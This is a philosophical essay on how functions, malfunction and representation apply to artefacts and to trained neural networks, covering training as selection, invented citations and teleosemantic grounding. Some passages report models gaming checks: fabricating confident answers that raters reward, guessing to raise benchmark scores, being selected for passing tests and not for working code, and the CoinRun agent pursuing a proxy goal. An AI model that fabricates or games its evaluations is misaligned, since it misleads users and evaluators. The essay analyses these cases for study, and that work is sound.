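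Baker thinks that an amulet has the function of protecting its owner, because somebody intended it to do that. But she doesn't count its failure to protect anyone as a malfunction. She defines a malfunction as a failure to perform an intended function that is physically possible, when a competent person tries to use the artefact in the conditions it was designed for. So a car without fuel isn't malfunctioning, and neither is a perpetual motion machine that stops.

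This solution is tidy, but it allows an artefact to fail to perform its function without malfunctioning. Every perpetual motion machine fails to do what it is supposed to do, yet none malfunctions on Baker's definition. Someone who thinks that every such failure is a malfunction will want a reason for the exception. The fact that no machine could have succeeded seems more like an excuse for the failure than a reason to say that the machine met its standard.

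Preston has proposed a criterion on which phantom functions can be proper functions. *The Problem of Phantom Functions* (2017) objects that her criterion can't account for the purposive and normative side of proper functions, and that it conflicts with her own account of how copies of new prototypes acquire their functions. A copying theorist could instead look for something talismans really do. If people kept making them because they comforted their owners, comfort may be their function, whatever the owners believed. This answer keeps the requirement of past success, but it implies that everybody who bought a talisman was mistaken about what it was for.

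The ICE theory seems to imply that the buyer of a worthless remedy can be justified in ascribing a function to it when the seller is not. A buyer who trusts a respectable label may have adequate evidence that the remedy works, while a seller who knows it is worthless has none. This difference is acceptable in a theory of justified belief but awkward in a theory of what the remedy is really for.

An archaeologist who found a thousand fertility talismans could tell from their careful, repeated shape that people valued them. If they all came from cradles, she might also guess something about their purpose. But neither an intact talisman nor a smashed one makes people fertile, so she couldn't distinguish the good specimens from the broken ones by testing how well they work.

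### A hammer that only holds doors open

In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss a hammer that someone starts to use only as a doorstop. Steve thinks most philosophers would say that there is no deep fact about whether it has gained a new function, because that depends on our intentions. Ramana, who is looking for function in the arrangement of the matter itself, says that the hammer always had the doorstop function. But the same reasoning would give it a vast number of functions, since it could do many other things.

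Preston's pluralism handles this case well. The hammer is still for driving nails, because that is why people kept making hammers, and in this house it also has the system function of holding the door open. If the handle splits, it is a broken hammer but may work as well as before as a doorstop. The ICE theory gives much the same result, with holding the door open as an alternative use.

A tool might remain the same kind of tool even if everybody starts using it differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that we wouldn't class flatirons as doorstops even if every flatiron were now holding a door. But if factories began to cast new flatirons because the old ones held doors well, on the copying view the new ones would have a new function, as the basset's ears do.

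The archaeologist might find this hammer beside a door, with no marks on its striking face, and take it for a doorstop, but its shape should make her doubt that. John suggests that an object looks optimized for a purpose if its shortest description is as whatever best serves that purpose within certain limits. Driving nails explains the hammer's long handle and flat steel face, but holding a door doesn't, since almost any heavy lump can do that.

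Steve objects that a rock can also have a short description, based on the physics that formed it, although it isn't for anything. John answers that we should look at how much shorter the description gets when we add a purpose to what we already know. That seems a sensible way to choose between guesses. However, an archaeologist who had never seen a nail might not guess its purpose, and the doorstop could score best among the purposes she tried.

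### Bad copies and bad designs

A key that bends in the lock is a bad key, but two such keys could be physically identical and bad for different reasons. One could be a defective copy of a sound design, because the design called for steel and the locksmith used something softer. The other could be a faithful copy of a defective design that called for soft metal.

Baker's examples of malfunction include both kinds. The mortar in a university library's brickwork contained too much sand, which looks like a construction fault. The Ford Pinto's fuel tanks exploded on impact because of a design fault. She adds damage as another source of malfunction, as when something punctured the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch.

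On the copying view, a defective copy differs from the model its maker was copying. A defective design can't be identified this way, because every faithful copy matches it, so the theorist has to look at the design's ancestors. For example, soft keys are supposed to turn locks because they descend from older keys that did, even if no soft key has ever turned one. On the ICE theory, a bad design is the fault of designers who were wrong about what their plan would achieve.

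More specimens would help the archaeologist here. She can learn little from one soft key. If she finds ninety-nine hard keys of the same pattern, the soft one is probably a bad copy. If all hundred are soft, the likely explanations are a bad design or a bad batch of metal, and comparing them with keys from another workshop might show which. But she can call the design bad only if she already thinks the objects are for turning locks, since they may be excellent as ornaments.

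Someone who learned the standard for cars from a hundred undamaged Pintos would learn to build the dangerous fuel tank, which all of them have. She would learn more from wrecks, because she could see that the tanks had exploded. But under Baker's definition, an explosion is a malfunction only if the designers had planned for the conditions in which it happened. If they had never planned for a collision from behind, the explosion seems not to count as a malfunction. Baker could reply that designers ought to plan for ordinary roads, but then the standard no longer comes only from what they intended. The archaeologist might get closer to the standard by comparing wrecked Pintos with other wrecked cars, provided she had already decided that they belonged in the same class.

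## Which history gives a trained AI system its function

A door key has a fairly simple history. Somebody designed the pattern, and locksmiths have copied it since. The model behind a chatbot has a longer history. Developers planned it, an algorithm adjusted its weights, the developers chose one version over others, and they or their customers then ran copies of it for their own purposes. Any of these steps might determine what the model is supposed to do. The steps also concern different objects, because the algorithm changes weights, developers choose between whole sets of weights, and a customer mostly cares about the answer.

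### What counts as one specimen

An observer who wants to compare good AI specimens with bad ones has to decide what to compare. She could choose:

- a single weight;
- an internal component, such as a layer or a group of units that work together;
- a checkpoint, which is the full set of weights as developers saved it at some point in training;
- a copy of a released model, running on somebody's machines;
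- a model line, which is a developer's series of related models;
- a single conversation, or run, with one user.

The choice of history matters even for a trivial mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In each of ten separate trials, it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

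If the specimens are V3's conversations, the wrong answer is typical, so none of them is defective by an average like Boorse's. If the specimens are the models in DeepSeek's line, V3 is worse than R1 at counting letters. If they are copies of V3, a copy that miscounts is a faithful one, because V3 miscounts too. Looking for a defective component may not help either, since every component could be doing its usual job on input that makes letters hard to count. Kalai and colleagues point out that such models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, and not letter by letter.

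Judging a single weight on its own makes little sense, because a number that suits one network may be useless in another. But if a disk error changes a weight, that weight is defective as a copy of the number in the original file.

Components are more promising, but some last across runs and others don't. Rabiza describes a mechanistic approach to explaining neural networks, which looks for functionally relevant components such as neurons, layers, circuits or activation patterns. A layer lasts as long as the weights do, whereas an activation pattern is the network's internal activity while it handles one input, so it belongs to a single run. An activation pattern can therefore go wrong in one conversation while the layer that produced it remains unchanged since training.

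### Whether training is selection

The usual training method is gradient descent. An algorithm runs the network on some examples and computes a loss, a number that is higher the worse the network did. For each weight, it then calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this many times.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call training a form of artificial selection. On their view, the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimizing the loss. Whether the comparison holds depends on which etiological theory one starts from.

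Wright's condition, that a thing is there because of what it does, looks easy for a trained weight to meet. The weight has its value because nearby values lowered the loss. The value itself has done nothing when the network acquires it, because the algorithm calculates the effect of a small change before making it. Strictly, the new value is like the first dark moth, whose color had not yet been selected for. But the steps are so small that this seems more like a curiosity than a serious objection.

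The requirement of rivals is harder to meet. Even Garson's broader theory requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Gradient descent adjusts a single network rather than selecting one from a population. The algorithm calculates what slightly different networks would do, but nobody builds those networks and they don't compete.

A defender could look for the population inside the network, as Garson does with connections in the brain. Ordinary training seems to meet his requirement only in part. The connections do affect one another. For example, if one group of units already detects edges, a second group that also detects them will lower the loss very little, and training may change what it does. But Garson's theory is about which items last, and an artificial connection that proves useless normally stays in place with a different strength. Pruning, in which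 developers remove weak connections, fits the theory better.

Nicholas Shea's theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) is broader because it allows learning from feedback to confer functions. A child who learns to throw by seeing where the ball lands develops a particular movement because of its results, without any selection among competing children. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that several philosophers have applied this kind of theory to machine learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give special weight to fine-tuning on human feedback, which they think can connect a model's internal states to the world in the way that meaning requires.

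Theorists required rivals so that pebbles and leaking hoses would not count as having functions. Gradient descent doesn't much resemble either case. Training keeps changing a weight in response to what the weight does, whereas nothing would have reshaped the leak if the gas had done something else. This explains why the finished network suits its task so well, and it is the kind of explanation that appeals to history offered in the argument over Swampman. So it seems reasonable to accept that training can confer functions, even if "selection" is a loose word for it. But those functions are lowering the loss and doing whatever helped to lower it, which may not be what anybody wants from the model.

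### Checkpoints, copies and model lines

Developers select in the ordinary sense when they compare several checkpoints on a set of tests, release the best and abandon the rest. If they choose a checkpoint for its test scores, scoring well is an effect that explains why it survived. On Kingsbury's view that any selection is enough, a single round might count, provided somebody then copies the chosen checkpoint.

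This choice is little evidence of what the components are for, though, because a developer who keeps a checkpoint keeps everything in it, including parts that added nothing to its scores. Those parts are like the noise a heart makes, which accompanies the pumping but doesn't explain why hearts were selected. To find out which parts explain the choice, an observer would need to know how the checkpoint would have scored without each of them.

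The copies of a released model fit Millikan's theory better than hearts do, because if a number in the original file had been different, the same number in each copy would have been different too. If companies keep making copies because earlier copies answered customers' questions, then answering customers' questions is a direct proper function of the later copies. The copies released on the first day had no such record. Millikan would presumably say that they derived a function from the developers' intentions, as a new kind of can opener does from its inventor's.

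A model line is more like a family of organisms. Developers may train a new version without using the old one's weights but reuse much of its code and data, which then play roughly the part that genes play for hearts. A training run that goes badly wrong would produce a malformed member of the line, though, as with a deformed heart, it might be unclear whether the result belonged to the line.

These histories can give one model different functions. Gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss, checkpoint selection favours whatever raises test scores, and copying favours whatever customers keep paying for. An etiological theorist can accept all of these functions, since Neander's definition allows one organ to have several. But unlike pumping blood and supplying oxygen, these functions can conflict, because a behaviour that raised the model's test scores may drive customers away.

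### Parts that nobody understood

People's intentions might settle the matter more simply. Developers can say what they built the whole system to do, so their intentions give it a function. It is harder to derive functions for its components this way, because nobody assigned them their jobs. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the beliefs about those components that such functions would require. The ICE theory seems to support him, since its first condition is a belief about what the object can do.

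The abstract tries to get around this with what it calls deployment functions, which it defines at two levels:

1. An AI system has a deployment function to do X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X.
2. A component has the deployment function F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the whole system.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained to predict text. The second definition doesn't require anyone to have beliefs about the component. The abstract's example is the concrete that Roman builders used in harbours, which is unusually durable in seawater, partly because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these plates, but they wanted concrete that survived in the sea. According to the abstract, the minerals therefore had the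 function of forming the plates.

The example is persuasive, but Hurshman could reply that the plates are merely the cause of something the Romans wanted, and that calling this a function adds nothing. The answer to this objection depends on whether the account meets the abstract's three requirements, which are that it allow for malfunction, allow internal states to misrepresent the world, and be relevant to what researchers are trying to explain.

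This account is supposed to improve on Cummins's by explaining malfunction. The deployed system is supposed to do something regardless of what an analyst wants to explain, so a component that fails to make its "characteristic contribution" is malfunctioning. But the second definition, as it stands, gives a component a function only if it contributes, so a component that contributes nothing seems to have no function. Cummins's account had the same problem with a stopped heart. The word "characteristic" avoids this by allowing a comparison with something else, perhaps the same component in other conversations or in other copies of the system. That works well for an occasional lapse, but it doesn't help with a component that fails every time in every copy, unless someone finds a wider reference class.

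### Whether researchers care about history

According to the abstract, only deployment functions meet the third requirement. Interpretability researchers study what the parts inside neural networks do, and the abstract describes their concerns as largely ahistorical. They want to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and build models that serve people better, so they care about how a component contributes to the tasks people use the model for now.

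This is true of only some of the work. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a network that learned modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The researchers found that the network first memorized examples and only later moved to a general method, in which it placed the numbers on a circle and added them there. Nobody needed the network to do sums, so the researchers can't have been interested in its present use, and their finding about memorization concerns its history.

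Present use also gives an unstable answer when users want opposite things. Suppose a shop uses a model to write fake customer reviews, and a review site uses another copy to catch them. By the first definition, the model has both functions. A component that tracks whether a review sounds sincere may help with both jobs. But suppose fine-tuning has also produced a component that makes the model refuse to write fake reviews. This component helps the model do what its developers designed it to do, but obstructs the shop's use of it. If the component stops working, it has malfunctioned by the developers' standard, even though the model is now more useful to the shop.

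The abstract's account could accommodate this without contradiction by making every function relative to a deployment. But its advantage over Cummins would shrink, because what a component is supposed to do would again depend on whose purpose one asks about. The phrase "design, deploy, or use" is very broad, since it gives a model a new function whenever one person tries something odd with it. The account could instead count only some uses, perhaps those that follow a standard use plan, but somebody would still have to decide which uses are standard.

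Training history at least explains why the refusing component exists, and the explanation is the same for the developers, the shop and the review site. A researcher who wants to predict how a model will fail at a new job may also need that history.

### A chatbot invents a citation

A librarian asks a chatbot for an article on how damp affects parchment. It gives her a believable author, title, journal and year, but the article doesn't exist. Kalai and colleagues found similar errors in May 2025 when they asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title, and none got the title or the year right.

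The pretraining objective assesses answers of this kind only indirectly, through the probability the model gives to text that people really wrote. If p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x, the loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts. All the probabilities must add up to one, so giving probability to the invented article leaves less for other texts. A model that perfectly matched a collection of true statements would never produce a false one. In that sense, the invented article falls short of the objective.

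But training a perfect model would take a prohibitive amount of data, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained model with less can be expected to make errors even if every training text is true. They begin with an easier task. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them drawn from the true training texts and half of them chosen at random from the plausible errors, and use the language model to sort them. Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and call it an error otherwise. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

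err ≥ 2 × err(sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err(sorting) is how often it puts a statement in the wrong pile. The ratio |V|/|E| is small for a subject such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their share of the true distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down.

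If nothing in the data helps to tell true birthdays from false ones, the model sorts them little better than chance, and the bound implies that most of the birthdays it generates will be wrong. A related result for facts that follow no pattern implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Article titles are less arbitrary than birthdays, but many are just as rare. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get the title of Einstein's dissertation wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026), which takes up their account, tests models on concepts that don't exist, so anything a model asserts about one is made up. Models responded to these concepts much as they did to rare real ones. This supports the idea that invention is related to rarity, although it doesn't test the bound itself.

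Under the pretraining objective, then, the librarian's citation is the kind of miss that a good model will often make. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain hasn't failed because the day stays dry. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never invent an article, but it would do terribly on the objective. Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that every system must make such errors. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise said it didn't know would avoid them. Their theorem also assumes a division between valid statements and errors, so it can't be what makes the citation an error.

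The verdict is less certain if we look at fine-tuning, because it depends on what the developers rewarded. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their judgments learns this preference, and the same paper says that a plausible fabrication then scores higher than an admission of ignorance. If that happened in the librarian's case, fine-tuning reinforced inventing the article, and an etiological theorist should say that the chatbot worked properly. She should say the opposite if the raters looked up every source and marked down the false ones. Kalai and colleagues mention evidence that training on human feedback reduces some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy theories, so such training does not always encourage falsehood.

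Test scores complicate the history further. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Someone who is 20% sure of an answer expects 0.2 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know", so under this scoring she should always guess. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses will outscore the one that answers "I don't know", and developers who choose checkpoints by score will keep the one that guesses.

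Inventing citations would not be a selected effect here, because the wrong guesses earned no reward. Training favored guessing because some guesses were right, just as sperm exist today because a few earlier sperm reached an egg. On Millikan's theory, the habit of guessing would have the function of producing right answers, and the invented article would be an unsuccessful guess, not a defective one. The charmed raters, by contrast, rewarded the fabrication itself, though either history could lead to the same sentence on the librarian's screen.

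The developers' intentions give a plainer answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, says that training after pretraining should produce a model that doesn't output confident falsehoods, except where they are appropriate, as in fiction. By that standard the citation is a failure. It also seems to be a malfunction on Baker's stricter definition, as long as the developers meant the chatbot to handle such requests, because admitting ignorance was physically possible and the librarian used the chatbot competently. If other copies do the same, the fault lies in the design, as it did with the Pinto's fuel tank.

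If deployment determines function, whether an output is defective depends on the deployer's purpose. The chatbot malfunctioned when it gave a false citation in the library's service for finding sources. But if the librarian next wants false references for a class on spotting them, the same citation is a good specimen, like the novelist's invented book. The model hasn't changed between the two requests, yet a component that helps make titles believable works against the library's purpose in the first and serves it in the second.

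Even so, the library's purpose doesn't explain why the chatbot invented the article in the morning. It did so because of its pretraining on rare facts and later rewards for confidence or guessing, which are part of its training history. This counts against the claim that researchers should prefer deployment functions because their concerns are ahistorical. Someone who wants to stop the inventions needs the library's purpose to recognize them as failures, and probably also needs the training history to know what to change.

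Kalai and colleagues propose changing the tests so that each question states a threshold t and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Guessing would then raise the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses seven points on average. If developers chose checkpoints on such tests, the surviving models would have been selected partly for admitting ignorance. An old model and a new one might still invent the same article. An etiological theorist could say that only the new one had malfunctioned, even though the librarian would reject both answers.

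## Function, representation and error inside neural networks

The librarian rejected the chatbot's citation because it was false. A bent key is defective but not false, because a key isn't about anything. If a chatbot can be wrong about articles on parchment, something inside it presumably stands for such things. Philosophers call this kind of inner state a representation, and many think a state can misrepresent only if it has a function.

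### Why a correlation can't be wrong

Smoke carries information about fire because the two usually go together, but it never misrepresents fire. When a smoke machine fills a theatre, the smoke has another cause and isn't a false report of a fire.

Researchers often use "representation" for any state that carries information in this way. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, call this the least restrictive of three conceptions they find across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. On this conception, a person's heart rate represents her excitement. This is enough if a researcher only wants to know what information a layer of a network contains, but it can't be used to identify misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for things on her right, although her visual states carry as much information about the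 scene as anyone's. This conception also doesn't settle what a state represents. For example, the activity of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with edges in the image, the boundaries of objects and bits of texture.

Suppose a unit in a network responds to cats and, in poor light, to foxes. We would like to count its responses to foxes as errors, but if the unit represents the wider class of cats and dimly lit foxes, with which it correlates even better, it is never wrong. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made well known.

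If the unit is *supposed* to respond to cats, then responding to a fox is an error, however often it happens. Teleosemantic theories explain error this way. They all hold that what a state represents depends on functions, but they disagree about which functions matter.

### Producers, consumers and tasks

In *Biosemantics* (1989), Millikan distinguishes the producer of a sign from its consumer. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers take cover. Taking cover helps them only if there is danger, so the slap stands for danger, whatever made the first beaver slap. Even if most slaps are false alarms, the practice survives because the danger was sometimes real, just as sperm survive because a few reached an egg.

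The producer and consumer of a representation can be parts of one organism. Some bacteria that are harmed by oxygen contain tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere steer them down and away from the oxygen-rich surface. The magnets' pull correlates best with magnetic north, but for Millikan it represents the direction of oxygen-free water, because that is where the bacteria need to swim. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead the bacteria upwards, the pull misrepresents where the safe water is, although the magnets work perfectly.

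Neander's informational teleosemantics, set out in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), instead bases content on the system that produces a representation. The theory covers the simple states involved in perception. A sensory system has the function of going into certain states in response to certain things, and each state represents whatever the system is supposed to produce it in response to. The state's usefulness to later processes doesn't help determine its content.

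Shea first asks what task the system has the function of performing. That function may come from learning as well as from evolution. He then asks which relation between an inner state and the world explains how the system succeeds at that task. If a rat finds cheese because one of its inner states correlates with the cheese's position, that state represents the position, even if it also correlates with the texture of nearby walls.

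### The frog

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) is the source of the standard test case for these theories. It describes fibres in the optic nerve that respond to small dark objects moving across the frog's field of view. A frog will snap at almost any such object, including a pellet, and it will starve among dead flies because they don't move.

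In the ponds where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were flies and most flies were food. A frog that caught one thing usually caught all three. So the history of selection seems to fit at least three accounts of what the frog's signal stands for, and they disagree about unusual cases:

| If the signal stands for | A pellet makes it | A poisonous fly makes it |
|---|---|---|
| a small dark moving thing | true | true |
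| a fly | false | true |
| food | false | false |

Millikan holds that the frog's signal represents food, because the frog's stomach benefits only from food. Neander holds that it represents a small, dark, moving thing. She draws on experiments with toads, which will hunt a strip of cardboard that moves lengthwise like a worm but mostly ignore the same strip when it moves sideways. Scientists explain toad vision by citing size, shape and motion, not nutrition. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual mistake, but it would make one if damage to its visual system caused the signal to fire at a large motionless rock.

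Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) offers a way to narrow the choice. Sober describes a toy that sorts balls by dropping them through smaller and smaller holes, so that only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls are all green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small. Color makes no difference to whether a ball falls through, so a small red one would also have reached the bottom.

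Sober's distinction excludes properties that merely accompany the relevant ones, such as the buzzing of flies that frogs catch by sight. But it doesn't clearly settle whether the frog's snapping was selected for catching food or for catching small dark moving things. Catching the flies was useful because they were food, and the frog could catch them because they were small, dark and moving. An etiological theorist facing the same choice about the heart could accept both pumping blood and supplying oxygen as its functions. Accepting both is harder for content, because the frog's representation would then be both true and false when it snapped at something small, dark and moving that wasn't food.

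Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries about exact content are misguided once we treat a theory of representation as a scientific, explanatory theory. That may be right for frogs, which seldom encounter pellets, but it is harder to accept for trained networks, because people often use them where properties that occurred together in training no longer do.

### How a text-trained model might refer to the world

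A language model has never seen a fly. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine a superintelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut, and its replies don't seem to be *about* coconuts except to the people who read them.

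Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* reached its final form in February 2026, argue that a text-trained model can escape this predicament. They call a link between a representation and the thing it represents referential grounding. They don't claim that models understand language or have minds. Spelled out in steps, their main argument runs as follows:

1. An internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection or learning has given it the function of doing so.
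2. The states of a text-trained model can carry information about the world, because people who deal with the world wrote the text.
3. Training stabilizes internal states because of what they contribute to the model's outputs.
4. Fine-tuning on human preferences rewards answers partly for being true, and their truth depends on how the world is.
5. Some states persist through fine-tuning because the information they carry makes true answers more likely.
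6. Those states therefore have the function of carrying that information, and they refer to what it is about.
7. The outputs that those states help to cause are therefore about the world too, whether or not anybody interprets them.

The first premise comes from the theories of Millikan, Neander and Shea. The second is easy to accept given how much people learn from others. For example, few of us have been near enriched uranium, but our thoughts can still refer to it. The third depends on training being similar enough to selection, which seemed reasonable for gradient descent.

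Most of the difficulty is in the fourth and fifth premises. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next piece of text, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so, such as giving accurate answers. Unlike prediction, which concerns only text, giving accurate answers concerns the world, so a state that helps the model do this can succeed or fail depending on the facts. A model can have such states without being reliable. For example, a chatbot that invents some of its citations can still have states that refer to journals, provided that training selected those states for tracking facts about journals.

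But, as with the invented citation, much depends on what the raters rewarded. If they judged answers by how true they sounded, training selected for sounding true to raters, which is the model's equivalent of a small dark moving thing. So the fourth premise may hold only for some models or subjects. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for this by limiting the claim to areas where the tuning emphasized accuracy.

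Replacing raters with automatic checks removes the influence of the raters' taste, but a program that passes every test in training may still not do its job. A model trained this way could therefore be selected for passing the tests rather than for writing programs that work.

### Whether predicting text is enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. The same situation can be described in many ways, so although a model could memorize the descriptions, it can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation that produced it. Training to predict text well would then favour states that track the world.

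Their best evidence concerns Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model called Othello-GPT only to predict moves in written records of games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its internal activity still came to encode which squares were empty and whose piece was on each of the others. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then altered this activity so that it encoded one of the opponent's pieces as the player's own. The model's predictions changed to suit the altered board, which shows that the model used the information. A correlation between its activity and the board wouldn't have been enough to show this.

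The frog's problem is harder to resolve here. In Othello, the sequence of moves completely determines the position, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated fact about the text. Sober's question has no clear answer, since nobody could have changed the position while keeping the moves the same. Some of the training games were also random sequences of legal moves produced by a program, so there was no physical board for the state to be about. It is reasonable to reply that the state is about an abstract position, much as a blindfold chess player's thoughts are, but that is quite different from referring to uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves stress that games are a special case, with fixed rules that ordinary conversation lacks.

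They extend the argument to what a model learns from examples in a user's request, without any change to its weights. In one experiment, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 some colour words with their numerical codes and asked it for the codes of other colour words, which it did well. The examples set a standard that depends on what the colours are like, and according to the argument, this gives the model's states a function for as long as the exchange lasts.

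### Easier and harder routes to the same conclusion

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar conclusion without depending on fine-tuning. They argue that language models meet the main conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation, which makes their argument less dependent on any one theory. On the teleosemantic view, if the weights have the function of lowering the loss, then internal states that help lower it by tracking the world can represent the world. But having a mind also requires dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive.

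Patrick Butlin is more restrictive in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021). He argues that a pure language model performs only linguistic tasks and so can't represent concrete objects. A chatbot may be different because it can have tasks outside language, such as helping someone book a table. It could then share its users' concepts by taking part in their conversations, just as a person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms. On Butlin's view, giving a model a different task could therefore do more to help it represent objects than improving its text prediction.

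Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think theories of this kind need adjusting before anyone applies them to machines. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they discuss a program that labels a loan applicant "high risk". They argue that factors outside the program can fix the label's meaning, as they do for human words, but that we should remove the features of existing theories that merely reflect how humans happen to be. They go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), where they start from the observation that chatbots answer questions and infer that chatbots have knowledge, beliefs and intentions.

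That reverses the order of teleosemantics, which tries to explain what makes something an answer. The reversed order has the advantage of starting from something everyone can observe. But an observer who doesn't already know whether the novelist's chatbot is reporting a book or inventing one can't tell from the sentence.

### A model with no history

The etiological view of reference faces a version of the Swampman case. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose randomly set weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. They accept that its states refer to nothing, because no learning gave them functions. In a second case, pretraining alone happens to produce the same weights as a fine-tuned model. The pretrained model's states have whatever reference pretraining can give them, but lack the reference that the fine-tuned model's states got from fine-tuning.

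This is hard to reconcile with a 2026 restatement of their argument, in which Coelho Mollo and Millière ask that a theory of content help predict what happens when researchers intervene on a network's states. The accidental network would respond to every intervention exactly as its trained twin does, so if only one of the two has content, content adds nothing to the prediction. History might still explain why the trained network's successes are no accident, which was also the best defence of etiological theories against Swampman.

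*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) had raised a related question much earlier, whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding. Grindrod (2024) similarly finds it odd that meaning should depend on a fairly marginal procedure such as fine-tuning, when most of a model's impressive abilities come from elsewhere. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and impressiveness are separate, since a frog's visual states have meaning and a frog isn't very impressive. The reply works, but it confirms that a model's good performance alone doesn't show whether its states refer to anything.

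### Two objections from 2026

Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that teleosemantics explains what a state represents in a system that already uses its states as guides, but has difficulty explaining how representation begins. Selection itself presupposes no representation. But a state qualifies for a teleosemantic description only if it is part of an organized system that uses it, and Wu argues that a theory of the first representation would have to explain this organization.

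Brian Skyrms's *Signals* (2010) gives a partial answer by studying simple signalling games. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and chooses one of two signals, and a receiver then chooses one of two acts. At first both choose at random. Whenever the act suits the state, both become slightly more likely to repeat what they did. If the two states are equally likely, the players end up with a working code. Neither player has to use signs competently at the start, because they learn to send and use them together. Training adjusts the layers of a network at the same time, so they could plausibly develop in the same way.

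Wu would probably not call the result a representation in the relevant sense, since a state must also be able to fail by a standard recognized within the system's own organization. This condition is demanding, and it isn't obvious that a frog meets it. The objection is therefore serious for anyone trying to explain how content-using minds began. It is weaker against the claim that some of a model's states refer, which is about what gives those states their content.

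*How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu 2023, published in 2026) argues against that claim. A cat tracking a mouse is in touch with the mouse without words, and a child who learns the word "cat" attaches it to a pattern that her encounters with cats have already formed. For Cojocariu, teleosemantics gained its credibility from cases like frogs, which went hungry when their detectors misfired. Language models were instead selected for adequate language, and their selection history "borrows its world-connection from human raters".

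Coelho Mollo and Millière can repeat that we too depend on other people for our connection with uranium. Cojocariu could answer that a person who has never seen uranium has at least handled stones and metal, while a text-trained model has handled nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that depending completely on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case. The two sides disagree about whether this difference affects only how a state comes to refer or whether it refers at all. If an indirect chain is enough for one thought about uranium to refer, it is hard to see why having many such chains and no direct ones should prevent reference altogether, though it may make the states much poorer guides to the world.

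The objection applies less well to some newer systems. Developers now train robots' models on images, bodily states and records of movements, together with language, and keep the internal states that help the robot act successfully. A dropped cup can then count as a failure without a rater reading anything. But a camera or a body alone is not enough, because a model that only learns to match pictures with captions may represent nothing beyond patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a separately controlled robot gives the language model no new reference.

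Even if the argument succeeds, a model's states may not represent the things we have words for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content of these states may be partly or wholly alien, because the model's unusual training could favour states that divide up the world differently than we do. Two experiments that predate most of this debate show how that could happen.

### The coin at the end of the level

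In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the game. Only the coin earned a reward, and it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. They tested the agent on levels with the coin somewhere else. It still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran to the end and ignored the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels, agents missed it much less often.

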